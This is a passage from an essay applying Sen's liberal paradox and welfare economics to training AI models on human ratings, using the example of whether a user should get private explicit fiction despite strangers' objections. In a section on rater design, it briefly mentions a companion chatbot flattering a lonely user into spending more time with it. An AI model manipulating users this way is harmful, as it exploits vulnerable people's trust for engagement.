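| 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 1: a circle |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 3, then 1, then 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 3, then 2, then 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 first, the others in any order |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 last, the others in any order |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2, then 3, then 1 |

These two rankings are consistent under Mishra's assignment of rights, but one other assignment does produce Sen's circle. It would give A a personal right to decide whether the model calls the party fascist or not fascist, and B a personal right to decide whether it says "not fascist" or "complicated". Since everyone who asks gets the same answer, neither choice lies in anybody's personal sphere. The circle would therefore show nothing about private preferences, even though it is mathematically sound.

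Mishra also concludes that a model trained in this way will always violate some user's private preferences, which is more than the theorem supports. The theorem guarantees only that some profile of preferences produces a conflict, and by Blau's count just four of the 5,625 two-person profiles do.

Ratings may also be unable to produce Sen's conflict because they compare outcomes for one user at a time. In Ana and Ben's circle, both neighbours preferred (on, off) to (off, on), and those two states differ in both neighbours' entries. A rater who compares a story with a refusal for Ana compares states that differ only in her entry. Nobody asks raters whether they would prefer that only Ana got a story or that only Ben did. Ratings can therefore contain many nosy preferences about Ana and still lack the unanimous preference that would complete the circle.

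### What survives of the argument

If a company fits one reward model to raters who disagree, the result can go against what some of them want. Suppose Mishra's two raters each compare every pair of answers equally often. Answer 3 wins three of its four comparisons, answer 2 wins two and answer 1 wins one. The best-fitting scores are about 0.76 for answer 3, 0 for answer 2 and −0.76 for answer 1. The Borda count gives the same order, with 5, 4 and 3 points. Training would therefore favour answer 3, "complicated", although B wanted "not fascist" above it.

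The raters were evenly split between those two answers, yet the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer "complicated" 68% of the time. The gap comes from how each answer did against "fascist". This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count did with Prude and Lewd.

Mishra is also right that the method of combining ratings matters, but the example used to show this contains a mistake. Suppose that 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting picks answer 2, which has 45% of first places, and not answer 1 as Mishra says. Majority voting compares the answers two at a time and produces Condorcet's circle, since 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, whereas Mishra says it picks answer 2. Answer 1 does win, with 55%, if the answer with the fewest first places is dropped and its votes go to those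 raters' second choice. The Borda count picks answer 2. Mishra recommends that companies publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model when it is released.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) still cites Mishra for the stronger claim that training on human ratings "must necessarily override personal preferences". That is true if users disagree and must all receive the same answer, but it would be just as true if the company's chief executive chose the answer or the users voted on it. If users agree, or if each can have a different answer, training need not override anyone's preference about their own answer.

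Libert and colleagues do not rely on this claim for their experiments, and their use of Sen's own result is sounder. In one test, they check whether a model avoids an option when every stakeholder prefers the alternative and every relevant authority permits it. They argue that Sen's conflict cannot arise in such a case, which is correct when there are only two options to compare. They tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a bank's privacy policy. Rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant could alter how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. If models are as sensitive to wording when people ask for private fiction, whether Ana gets her story may depend as much on her phrasing as on what any rater thought she should have.

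## Excluding nosy preferences

Since ratings do not separate a dislike of how Ana's story is written from a dislike of her having it, a natural remedy is to count only the first. Philosophers and economists have defended versions of this remedy since the 1970s. Some assume that nobody has nosy preferences. Others would have a planner remove them before adding up everyone's satisfaction. Sen proposed that people say which of their own preferences they want society to follow. Ana and Ben fare differently under each proposal.

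### How faint dislikes add up

Suppose that an AI system chooses whichever policy produces the greatest total satisfaction, and that we can measure satisfaction in dollars. Ana gains g from her story. Each of m objectors loses l every time somebody privately receives such a story. The story changes the total by g − ml, so the system refuses when

m > g/l.

If the story is worth $5 to Ana and each objector loses one cent, more than 500 objectors would together lose more than she gains, which favors refusal. If 1% of a country's 200 million adults object, the total favors refusal as long as each loses more than a four-thousandth of a cent.

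The number of requesters doesn't affect whether the total is positive or negative, because each new story adds another gain of g and another loss of ml. If r people each receive one story, the total is r(g − ml). The losses of 501 objectors, at a cent a story each, would therefore outweigh the gains of a hundred million readers. But each objector would then have to lose a million dollars' worth of satisfaction, which is hard to believe of people who mind a single story so little.

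It is more plausible that Ben minds the permission. He knows that the assistant writes such stories for adults, this costs him l once, and he does not keep count. The total is then rg − ml, and refusal wins when

m/r > g/l.

Now only the ratio of objectors to requesters matters, so the result is the same for a village and a nation. With ten objectors for every requester and a gain of $5 per requester, refusal is better overall if each objector loses more than 50 cents. If each loses only one cent, the requester's gain easily outweighs the objectors' losses.

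Ben's loss might also grow with the number of stories, but more and more slowly. Suppose a hundred stories bother him ten times as much as one, so that his loss from r stories is l√r. If there are ten objectors per requester, each requester gains $5, and each objector loses one cent from the first story, the system allows the stories when there are fewer than 2,500 requesters and refuses when there are more. A larger population therefore counts against Ana again if each objector's loss grows at all with the number of people like her.

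The choice between these models depends on what satisfaction means. If it is a feeling, Ben loses nothing from a story he never hears about, so the model with a single loss fits him better. If it is the fulfilment of preferences, every story frustrates Ben's, whether or not he knows of it, so each one adds a loss.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the same arithmetic against utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total satisfaction. He imagined a majority so prejudiced that they found it very disagreeable just to know a small minority lived among them. Adding up satisfactions might then favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh what the Jews suffered. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the desire need not be intense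 if enough people share it. However weak the desire and however great the suffering, the total will favour persecution if there are enough persecutors for each victim. An AI's refusal to write someone a story is trivial beside persecution, but the ratio is very large when one person makes a request and millions of strangers have an opinion about it.

Giving nosy preferences less weight only raises the number of objectors needed to stop Ana. A system that counted each objector's loss at a thousandth of its size would refuse her once there were more than 500,000 objectors instead of 500, and 1% of our imaginary country is two million people. Chang concludes that a liberal has to exclude such preferences entirely. Adding something for the value of choosing freely, which the economist John Harsanyi thought any reasonable utilitarian should do, isn't enough either. If Ana's freedom to choose is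 worth a further $45 to her, the threshold rises from 500 objectors to 5,000.

### Assuming that people mind their own business

A theorist can avoid this conflict by restricting the domain, so that the social choice rule has to give an answer only when nobody is nosy. This means that each person *i* is indifferent between states x and y whenever the public features are the same (x₀ = y₀) and *i*'s own entry is the same (xᵢ = yᵢ), even if other people's entries differ.

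With the public features fixed, Sen's conflict disappears, even under the strong Pareto principle. Everybody is now like Carla, so each step in a circle would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and such steps can't lead back to the starting point.

The restriction does not help Ana, however, because Ben does care about her entry. The domain excludes both the profile in which he would rather she had no story and the one in which the two neighbours would rather swap, so the rule gives no answer for either. Sen at least proposed a change in people like Ben, hoping they would learn to respect one another's choices, whereas the restriction only excludes their preferences.

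Some economists build a similar restriction into the definition of a right. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) studies a planner who combines the preferences of people who disagree about how likely various events are. Roughly, the planner has to ignore somebody's preferences entirely unless there is one set of probabilities that everybody finds most plausible. In discussing this result, Nakamura uses a condition called Liberalism, citing Sen. It applies to options that matter to only one person, such as the colour of that person's shirt. If that person likes one such option at least as much as another, so must the planner.

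Once Ben minds what Ana reads, Liberalism no longer protects her story, because the story no longer matters only to her. Liberalism is weaker than the Pareto principle, so anyone who accepts that principle already accepts Liberalism. Sen made the same complaint about Hillinger and Lapham's version of liberalism in 1971. Nakamura also proves that if a planner satisfies Liberalism and follows shared preferences between outcomes that involve no uncertainty, the planner must rank those outcomes by a weighted sum of everybody's utility. Ben's dislike enters that sum with whatever weight he has, and enough people like him will outweigh Ana. This is not a problem for Nakamura's paper, which is about disagreement over probabilities, but a planner who is liberal in this sense may still forbid her story.

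### Striking nosy preferences out

Even if some people do object to others' private AI use, a planner can refuse to count their objections. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, begins with a starving person. If we judge only by satisfaction, we cannot distinguish between the satisfaction he gets from being better fed and the satisfaction he would get from indulging his sadism. Goodin proposed "input filters", which keep certain classes of preference out of the calculation.

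To state the idea exactly, suppose that person *i*'s satisfaction in state x is

uᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x₀, xᵢ) + eᵢ(x),

where pᵢ comes from the public features and *i*'s own entry, and eᵢ comes from other people's entries. A planner who launders preferences chooses the state with the greatest sum of the p terms and ignores the e terms. If Ana wants her story and Ben would rather she didn't have it, the planner lets her have it, whether there is one Ben or a hundred million.

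When the two neighbours would both rather swap, the planner still picks the rights outcome, (off, on), because Ana's own taste is for no explicit fiction and Ben's is for having it. Both of them prefer (on, off), so a planner who counts only the p terms violates even the weak Pareto principle, as Chang shows with Prude and Lewd. Applying the principle only to laundered preferences removes the conflict, but it ignores the preference that Ana and Ben actually share. Laundering therefore does not reconcile personal rights with the Pareto principle as Sen stated it, and its defenders have to explain why we should give up part of that principle.

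Harsanyi argued that all our moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of malice, so Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be counted. At first Harsanyi kept benevolent preferences, including the extra concern people have for family and friends.

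The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities that others should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. Otherwise, he argued, a person's chance of getting what they want would depend on how much others respect or like them and their way of life, as well as on the competing demands for scarce resources. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's exclusion.

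Dworkin goes too far by also excluding personal preferences that derive from moral or political views, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this advice would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Similarly, if Ana keeps explicit fiction off her assistant because her religion forbids it, the planner would disregard her reason and might conclude that she would be better off with the stories. Chang quotes an economist who noted that nobody estimating the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council left out the Catholics who ate it from duty. Chang's own filter removes preferences about other people's lives and keeps preferences about one's own, whatever their source. The definition by entries does the same, which seems right.

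Some preferences do not split into p and e, however. If Ana wants whatever setting Ben has, how much she gains from having hers on depends on his. The filter works for tastes in fiction, which people mostly hold regardless of their neighbours' settings, but much less well for fashions.

### Ben means no harm

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought Harsanyi's narrower exclusion into the design of AI systems in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and he has to say what such a machine should do about people who enjoy the suffering of others. In simplified form, his model of Ben's overall satisfaction is

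w_Ben + C × w_Ana,

where each w is a person's well-being considered alone and C measures how much Ben cares about Ana's. If he is fond of her, C is positive, and if he enjoys her misery, it is negative. Russell agrees with Harsanyi that machines should ignore preferences for other people's suffering, which in this formula means giving no weight to a negative C.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise cites sadists as a case that defeats a pure theory of satisfying everybody's preferences. Few people would object to a machine that ignored sadists' preferences. But Ben is not a sadist. He wishes Ana well, and he would be delighted if she gave up explicit stories for detective stories that she enjoyed just as much, so his C is positive or zero. He dislikes the story and does not want Ana to suffer, so a machine that followed Russell's proposal would still count his objection. The same is true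 of most people who think a stranger should not have a companion chatbot or a picture that mocks a prophet, because they want the stranger to do something else and be happy doing it.

The proposal does resolve Sen's original conflict. Lewd would rather Prude read the novel than read it himself because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. Without that enjoyment, Lewd would rather read it himself. The two men then no longer both prefer that Prude read it, and the circle disappears. The same applies to the version of Ben who would rather swap because he thinks Ana is a prig. A filter against malice therefore handles the rare case that Sen's theorem needs, but it still counts ordinary objectors, whose many faint dislikes can still add up.

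### Letting people choose which preferences count

In 1976 Sen proposed a weaker Pareto principle that does not require a planner to judge people's motives. Each person ranks all the states and may also say which of those preferences they want society to count. Under the conditional weak Pareto principle, society must rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y *and wants that preference to count*.

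Ben might prefer the swap and still think that what Ana reads is none of his business. In this scheme, a person respects others' rights if a single complete and transitive ranking can include both the comparisons they want counted and everyone's decisions about their own personal sphere. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) call such a person a "liberal individual". Ben's full ranking, with Ana's entry first in each pair, was (on, on), then (on, off), then (off, on), then (off, off), which contains six comparisons.

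| Ben prefers | To | Can he let it count and respect Ana's right? |
|---|---|---|
| (on, on) | (on, off) | Yes, because only his own entry differs |
| (off, on) | (off, off) | Yes, because only his own entry differs |
| (on, on) | (off, off) | Yes, because it contradicts nobody's decision |
| (on, on) | (off, on) | No, because Ana decides and prefers the reverse |
| (on, off) | (off, off) | No, because Ana decides and prefers the reverse |
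| (on, off) | (off, on) | No, because his decision and hers together imply the reverse |

If Ben withdraws the last three and Ana withdraws nothing, society can adopt the ranking (off, on), (on, on), (off, off), (on, off). This ranking respects every decision that Ana and Ben make about their own assistants, and it overrides no shared preference that both want counted. Ben's tastes have not changed, and he would still be happier if they swapped.

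Building on Sen's idea, Suzumura showed in *On the Consistency of Libertarian Claims* (1978) that one person who respects others' rights can be enough to prevent a conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences, however large the society. Suppose Ben is that person, and let T be a transitive ranking that includes all the preferences he wants counted. Every comparison that a right settles agrees with T. A unanimous preference counts only if Ben wants it to, so it also agrees with T. Since every comparison that society must respect agrees with the same transitive ranking, these comparisons cannot form a cycle.

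This works only if a ranking like T exists. If Ana wants to copy Ben's setting and he wants to differ from hers, no restraint on his part will remove the circle. Society must also treat a comparison that Ben has withdrawn as one on which there is no agreement to follow. If it treated him as indifferent and applied the strong Pareto principle, Ana's preference for the swap would be enough to put (on, off) above (off, on), and the original circle would return.

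Chang doubts that the conditional principle is weaker than the ordinary one. If Ben decides, all things considered, that he does not want the swap to happen, then on Chang's view he does not prefer it, so there is no unanimous preference for it. Sen distinguishes a person's happiness from their choice. The swap would make Ben happier, but his liberal convictions may lead him to choose against it. Chang and Sen agree about what society should do when Ben decides against the swap, but disagree about whether to call the result a departure from the Pareto principle.

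One person who sets aside a nosy preference breaks the unanimity in Sen's conflict, but removes only one loss from a sum of many faint dislikes. If two million people object to Ana's story and the threshold is 500, at least 1,999,500 of them would have to withdraw their objections before the system stopped refusing her. A company that adds up preferences therefore cannot rely on the restraint of a few liberal users. It would have to exclude nosy preferences itself, which exposes it to objections that Sen's proposal largely avoids.

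### Whose business is it?

Excluding nosy preferences requires deciding which preferences are nosy, and that depends on where one person's private sphere ends. Gotoh and colleagues quote the economist M. J. Farrell, who in 1976 considered treating states that differ only in private matters as socially equivalent, so that society never chooses between them. He admitted that separating private matters from the rest "sounds purely formal". In practice, he thought, people who want to leave a good deal to individual decision will always fight people who want to leave very little, and nobody can settle the matter without value judgements and political dispute.

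Gotoh and colleagues contrast sleeping postures and shirt colours, which nobody disputes are private, with smoking in a public room where no convention yet says whether the smoker or the non-smoker has priority. A filter that protected "the smoker's own choice" would presuppose that the smoker has priority. Private requests to an AI system include both sorts of case. Ana's story is like the choice of shirt colour, while a request for a voice that imitates a dead singer is closer to the smoking case, since the singer's family may reasonably claim some say.

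New technology can also change which preferences count as nosy. Carlsmith, who defends a liberal tolerance of other people's odd pursuits, notes that nobody may torture a child in his own living room with the blinds drawn. He expects the same problem to arise with digital minds once people can make them suffer on a personal computer. A stranger's objection to a cruel role-play is nosy if the AI character feels nothing, but if the character can suffer, the objection is about how another individual is treated.

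Defenders of the filter can reply that every theory of rights has this difficulty. Sen's L\* assumes that certain pairs of states are Ana's to decide, and any privacy law makes a similar assumption. But then they must accept that laundering cannot settle a dispute about what is private, and at most can guide us after we have settled it. Gotoh and colleagues treat the assignment of rights as a social choice, made before anyone knows which particular preferences people will have and determined by people's rankings of whole systems of rights. At that stage Ben can say that he prefers a system in which explicit fiction is not a private matter. Nobody can exclude his view as nosy, because society has not yet decided what is private.

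### Convictions and good wishes

A believer who thinks a mocking picture wrongs God, or a feminist who thinks violent pornography degrades women, may be more offended by having that view filtered out than by losing a vote. Dworkin defended the exclusion partly by saying that counting external preferences means counting some people twice. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting, since the objector's deepest concern gets no weight while the requester's whim gets full weight. Chang thinks talk of double counting persuades only people who have already decided that these preferences should not count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

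Dworkin's better argument was that a utilitarian cannot be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, and the Nazi's wish amounts to a claim that it shouldn't. Chang notes that a utilitarian could count the wish without contradicting himself, but he would then, in part, be enforcing political views because they are popular, even though he believes they are false.

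Neither version shows that Ben's convictions are worthless, and the filter need not imply it. The believer objects to the picture because he thinks it is wrong, not because it harms him. Counting his claim in the total as a loss of, say, 30 cents misrepresents it, since he would not find the picture acceptable if somebody paid him a dollar. He can reasonably ask legislators to hear his argument and judge whether it is sound, and a planner who leaves his preference out of the total can still do that. Harsanyi allowed that people's wishes may rest on factual mistakes, and he wanted the total to reflect what they would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. A friend with evidence that the stories make Ana miserable can therefore affect the decision without having a vote on her reading, since the evidence bears on what Ana herself would want if she knew it.

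The filter also protects people's choices to act on their convictions in their own lives. Chang would count a moral preference not to encounter pornography as a reason to restrict its public display, because the preference concerns what the objector has to see. That preference would not be a reason to stop Ana from reading at home.

Excluding nosy preferences also excludes those of people who are glad that Ana has her stories. If nosy preferences count, and m people each lose l while s people each gain l from knowing that she is free to read what she likes, the total is g − (m − s)l. Her freedom then depends on whether her supporters nearly match her opponents in number. A liberal who wants strangers to have their freedom would presumably not want it to depend on how many other liberals there are.

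Removing impartial benevolence does not change which state has the highest total. Suppose everyone cares about each of the other n − 1 people's personal satisfaction at the same rate b. The full total is then (1 + b(n − 1)) times the sum of the p terms, so the same state maximises both. The filter changes the result only when people care about some more than others. If Carla has 40 friends who each gain 25 cents when she gets what she wants, her requests are worth $10 more than those of an equally keen man with no friends. Chang treats this kind of partiality as a reason to exclude altruistic preferences from public policy. It is a good reason when a company is deciding whom its assistant will serve, although excluding such preferences would be a poor rule for a family.

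### Turning a dislike into an injury

Once a planner announces that only effects on one's own life will count, objectors have an incentive to describe their dislikes as such effects. Ben can say that knowing about Ana's story distresses him, and his distress is surely an effect on his own life. Chang points out that if a person's goods include the satisfaction of external preferences, every external preference becomes a personal one, and Dworkin's distinction between the two disappears. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps the person's sensory or physical experiences.

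One could exclude any distress that would disappear if Ben stopped caring what Ana reads. This removes most dislikes restated as distress, but it is hard to apply and harsh on people whose distress is severe. Dworkin himself would have counted moral dislikes of public displays of pornography, because he thought nobody could separate them from simple taste.

A planner who accepts the distress as real still has some protection against small objections adding up to outweigh Ana's request. Ben may lose sleep because he knows that the assistant writes explicit fiction, but he cannot lose sleep over each of a million stories that he never hears about. Restating his preference as a harm therefore changes it from a loss on every use to something closer to a single loss, and single losses of a cent outweigh Ana's $5 only if there are more than 500 objectors for every requester. He also takes on a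 burden of proof, because others can investigate whether he sleeps badly and whether something short of refusing Ana would help. These limits will not expose every dislike disguised as a harm, but they make the disguise less useful.

### Asking raters about themselves

Dworkin did not expect officials to separate the personal and external parts of people's votes, because a ballot does not reveal them. He defended rights to free expression and to free choice in personal and sexual relations partly as a substitute for this sorting, since these rights prevent majorities from making decisions that probably rest on external preferences. An AI developer has a similar problem, because a rating does not reveal the two parts either. The developer can remove some requests from the ratings and write a rule that adults may have explicit fiction on request, or it can change the question it asks raters.

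To do the latter, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Show the rater a type of request and ask whether they would ever make one like it. If not, skip it.
2. Have the remaining raters write the request in their own words and choose the answer that they would rather receive.
3. Fit the reward model to these choices only, and record the context, so that the assistant learns what people who ask for explicit fiction want when they ask for it.
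4. Ask separately about harm to other people, and require the rater to say who would suffer it and how.

Of the 100 raters, 60 preferred a refusal to Ana's story and 40 preferred the story. If 35 of the 60 would never make such a request, the developer excludes them, leaving 25 who prefer the refusal and 40 who prefer the story. The refusal had scored about 0.4 points higher, and now the story scores about 0.47 points higher, though nobody has changed their mind. The remaining 25 may have thought the story badly written, and the developer still learns that.

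The method loses a lot of information, and for some requests the loss would be dangerous. Hardly any rater would ever ask how to make a bomb, and the few who say they would are the people whose preferences should least shape the answer. The other raters' objections concern their own safety, but the first step discards them along with the nosy ones. The fourth step is meant to recover them, but it works only if the developer lets raters' answers from that step override what requesters want.

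The developer would also lose the judgment of people who know more than the requester. A doctor may never ask an assistant what a rash means, yet be the only rater who can tell that the answer is wrong. Raters who are not lonely may notice that a companion chatbot is flattering a lonely user into spending more time with it, which the user may enjoy and rate highly. The developer could keep such people as judges of accuracy and manipulation, and ask them whether an answer serves the requester's aims instead of whether they approve of those aims. Raters will sometimes struggle to separate the two judgments, particularly when they think no sensible person could have the requester's aim.

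Smaller groups of raters also give less reliable results, and some people will deny wanting things they do want. An objector could claim to be a requester and then choose the refusal every time. Developers could look for raters who say they would ask for explicit fiction but never prefer it, but this would also flag some honest people with high standards.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. All the relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. This is attractive in Ana's case because we already have roles with settled norms about other people's tastes. A librarian, for example, doesn't ask the neighbours before lending her a novel. But the people negotiating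 the standards would first have to decide whether Ben is a relevant stakeholder in a story that Ana reads alone. If they included him, she could not get it without his agreement.

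## Letting people trade or waive their rights

Allan Gibbard's 1974 argument started from the discovery that personal rights can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. He argued that rights and the Pareto principle are compatible if people can sometimes waive their rights. Later writers proposed more simply that two people who both dislike the outcome their rights produce can sign a contract for something else. Ana is in a better position to negotiate such a contract if she and Ben each start with a right to decide about their own assistant.

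### A conflict over two shirts

Sen required only that two people each have the final say over one pair of states. Most liberals would want more. If the colour of Ana's shirt is her business, it should be her business whatever Ben is wearing. Under Gibbard's stronger condition, each person has some personal feature, such as a shirt colour, and has the final say over every pair of states that differ only in that feature.

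Suppose Ana and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. As in the earlier case of their assistants, she wants to match him and he wants to differ from her.

| Higher state | Lower state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | Ana blue, Ben white | Ana decides and wants to match |
| Ana blue, Ben white | Both blue | Ben decides and wants to differ |
| Both blue | Ana white, Ben blue | Ana decides and wants to match |
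| Ana white, Ben blue | Both white | Ben decides and wants to differ |

Each state ranks below another, and none of the four steps uses the Pareto principle. Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) explains the general result, which Farrell and Gibbard found. A "critical loop" is a closed chain of pairs of states in which every pair belongs to somebody's personal sphere and no one person owns them all. Rights alone contradict one another under some set of individual rankings if and only if the system of rights contains a critical loop. The four pairs in the table form a loop, and so do the four pairs that give Ana and Ben full control of their own assistants. Removing the loop would require taking one pair away, for example by letting Ana choose her shirt only when Ben wears white.

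Gibbard tried a milder repair, which protects a person's choice of a feature only if they want that feature whatever everyone else has. Neither Ana nor Ben has such an unconditional preference about shirts, so neither has a protected choice, and the circle disappears. But tastes in fiction usually are unconditional, and so are Ana's and Ben's when they would both rather swap. The repair therefore leaves their rights in place, and those rights still conflict with the preference they share.

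### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

Gibbard's next example borrows its characters from Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*, in which Edwin breaks his promise to marry Angelina, she sues him, and the judge marries her. *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism* (Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles, 2004) sets out the preferences Gibbard gave the characters.

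| Place | Angelina's ranking | Edwin's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Angelina marries Edwin | Both stay single |
| 2nd | Angelina marries the judge | Angelina marries Edwin |
| 3rd | Both stay single | Angelina marries the judge |

Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her happily married to the judge. The judge will go along with whatever she wants.

Edwin has a right not to marry, so society must rank "both single" above "Angelina marries Edwin". Angelina and the judge may marry if they like, so "Angelina marries the judge" ranks above "both single". But everyone prefers her marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, so the social ranking is circular. Edwin and Angelina have the same rankings as Prude and Lewd, with "both single" in place of "nobody reads".

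Gibbard's solution is to let a right lapse when using it would be pointless. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, restates the condition formally. Suppose a person has a right to have state x ranked above state y. The right lapses if there is another available state z such that

- the person likes y at least as much as z, and
- a chain of steps leads from x to z, and each step is either one that everyone prefers or one that somebody else prefers and has a right to.

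Edwin's right to stay single meets both conditions. If he refuses Angelina, she can use her own right to marry the judge, which Edwin likes less than marrying her himself, so his right lapses. Angelina keeps her right because staying single is already her worst outcome, so using it cannot leave her worse off. Society can then rank her marriage to Edwin first, her marriage to the judge second and "both single" last. Gibbard proved that rights limited in this way are compatible with the Pareto principle for every set of individual rankings.

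The rule also settles the case in which the two neighbours would rather swap. The first entry in each pair is Ana's assistant and the second is Ben's. Both neighbours prefer (on, off) to (off, on). Ana's right to (off, off) over (on, off) lapses because Ben would respond by turning his assistant on, which leads to (off, on). Ben's right to (on, on) over (on, off) lapses because Ana would respond by turning hers off, which also leads to (off, on). Their remaining rights put (off, on) above (off, off) and (on, on), so society can rank (on, off) first.

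The result for the shirts is less attractive. If Ana cares only about matching and Ben only about differing, all four of their rights lapse. This removes the contradiction, but it also takes away their control over what they wear, because society may choose any combination of shirts.

Karni also noticed that, under this rule, society's choice can change when an option it had not chosen disappears, which Arrow's idea of rational social choice forbids. When all three outcomes are possible, society picks the marriage of Edwin and Angelina. If the judge leaves town, Edwin's right applies again and both stay single.

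Barrett and colleagues think this is right. They give the couple's outcomes numerical utilities and count a person's utility as zero when it comes from violating somebody's right. Marriage to Edwin is worth 10 to Angelina and 5 to him, while staying single is worth 10 to him and nothing to her. If those are the only two options, she must have forced him to marry her, so her 10 does not count and "both single" wins by 10 to 5. If she could also marry the judge, Edwin has a reason to propose. The marriage is then voluntary, so both utilities count and it wins with 15. On this account, the circle arises only from combining comparisons that belong to different sets of options.

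### From a waiver to a contract

Gibbard's rule takes only people's rankings as input, so a person can lose a right without agreeing to give it up. With a contract, both people must agree. Prude promises to read the novel if Lewd promises not to, and both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it. Chang defends this solution, arguing that once people can trade their rights, an outcome that both would like to change will not last, because they will bargain for a better one.

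Ana and Ben can make the same bargain. She agrees to receive explicit fiction and he agrees to do without it, so they move from (off, on) to (on, off), which both prefer. No other bargain would work without money, because Ben ranks Ana's favorite state, (off, off), last and Ana ranks his favorite, (on, on), last.

In 1987 Harel and Nitzan proposed that people exchange the rights themselves. Ana would then decide about Ben's assistant and Ben about hers. She would turn his off and he would turn hers on, which gives (on, off) again and leaves no circle. But trading away a decision protects a person less than making a promise about it, since Ben could later decide something about Ana's assistant that she never expected. The exchange doesn't help with the shirts either. If Ana chooses Ben's shirt to match hers and Ben chooses Ana's to differ from his, they go round the same four states in the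 opposite direction.

Schwartz describes a cash version of the trade in a column for Econlib. If Lewd owns the last copy of the novel, he can sell it to Prude at a high price before reading it, and Prude can lock it away. Prude gets the outcome he likes best, and Lewd gets money that he values more than the book. This works because there is only one copy. There is no last explicit story for Ben to buy from Ana, because an assistant can write her another one in a minute.

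The single copy also makes Prude's side of the original bargain easier than Ana's. While Prude has the book, Lewd cannot read it, so Prude hardly needs Lewd's promise. Ana can turn on her own assistant, but that doesn't stop Ben from using his.

### Would a liberal sign?

Sen wrote in 1992 that rights of this kind should generally be open to exchange by mutual agreement, but he doubted that people with liberal values would want this particular contract. Lewd may think it good to read what one likes and let others do the same, and may therefore see no moral gain in getting Prude to read a book he hates. Sen argued that if people attach some importance to minding their own business, the "odd contract need not in fact materialize".

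Sen also objected that Gibbard's solution always gives up a right when rights conflict with the Pareto principle. A person's nosy preferences about other people's lives therefore always override their preferences about their own, which Sen found hard to justify.

The political theorists Brian Barry and Russell Hardin thought that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. Barry thought that a personal sphere protects people from unwanted interference but does not stop them from trading what is in it. Hardin counted the right to make contracts among the most important liberal rights, and called Sen "transparently wrong" to regard the outcome of such a trade as illiberal. If Prude freely agrees to read the book in return for Lewd not reading it, a liberal has no more reason to prevent this than any other foolish agreement between adults.

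Chang argues that Lewd cannot easily refuse the contract out of respect for Prude's right not to read the book, because Prude himself is asking to give up that right. Chang also answers the complaint that nosy preferences always win, pointing out that they outweigh only the same person's self-regarding preferences. Ana's wish to keep explicit fiction from Ben outweighs her own distaste for it, and this is her judgement about her own life.

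These replies show that a liberal may trade, but not that a liberal must. Lewd can dislike the idea of giving something up to make his neighbour uncomfortable, and a right to make contracts includes a right not to make them. So a company or a legislature cannot infer from two people's rankings that they would have agreed to a swap, and then impose it on them. Making Ana receive explicit fiction because she would have agreed to it is very different from letting her agree. Gibbard's rule, taken literally as a rule for society, ignores that difference.

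Sen's other objection is that the swap would be hard to enforce. Both neighbours gain from it, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other keeps it. Once Ben has turned his assistant off, Ana can quietly turn hers off too and reach (off, off), her favourite state. Once Ana has turned hers on, Ben can turn his back on. Similarly, Lewd may be unable to make sure that Prude reads the book after receiving it.

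Chang calls this a pragmatic problem, one that may make a good trade hard to achieve but doesn't make it bad. Sen accepted that a trade that fails for such reasons might still have been worth making. But enforcing a contract about someone's private reading also raises a question of principle. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, found the contract perfectly consistent with liberalism. A reader commented that the state would have to enforce it by making Lewd pay a penalty if he later picked up a copy of the book, and imprisoning him if he refused to pay. Holbo replied that a liberal state will inevitably enforce some stupid contracts but can rule out the worst ones. Another reader thought that no state worth calling liberal would enforce any agreement about sexual reading, although two friends might keep one by consent.

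Existing law gives the last reader some support. In *Upfill v Wright* (1911), an English court held that a landlord could not recover rent on a flat because he had rented it out knowing that a man would keep his mistress there. Courts are now less strict about people's private morals, but a judge asked to award damages because Ana had not opened her story would probably still find a reason to refuse.

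### Paying someone who is not nosy

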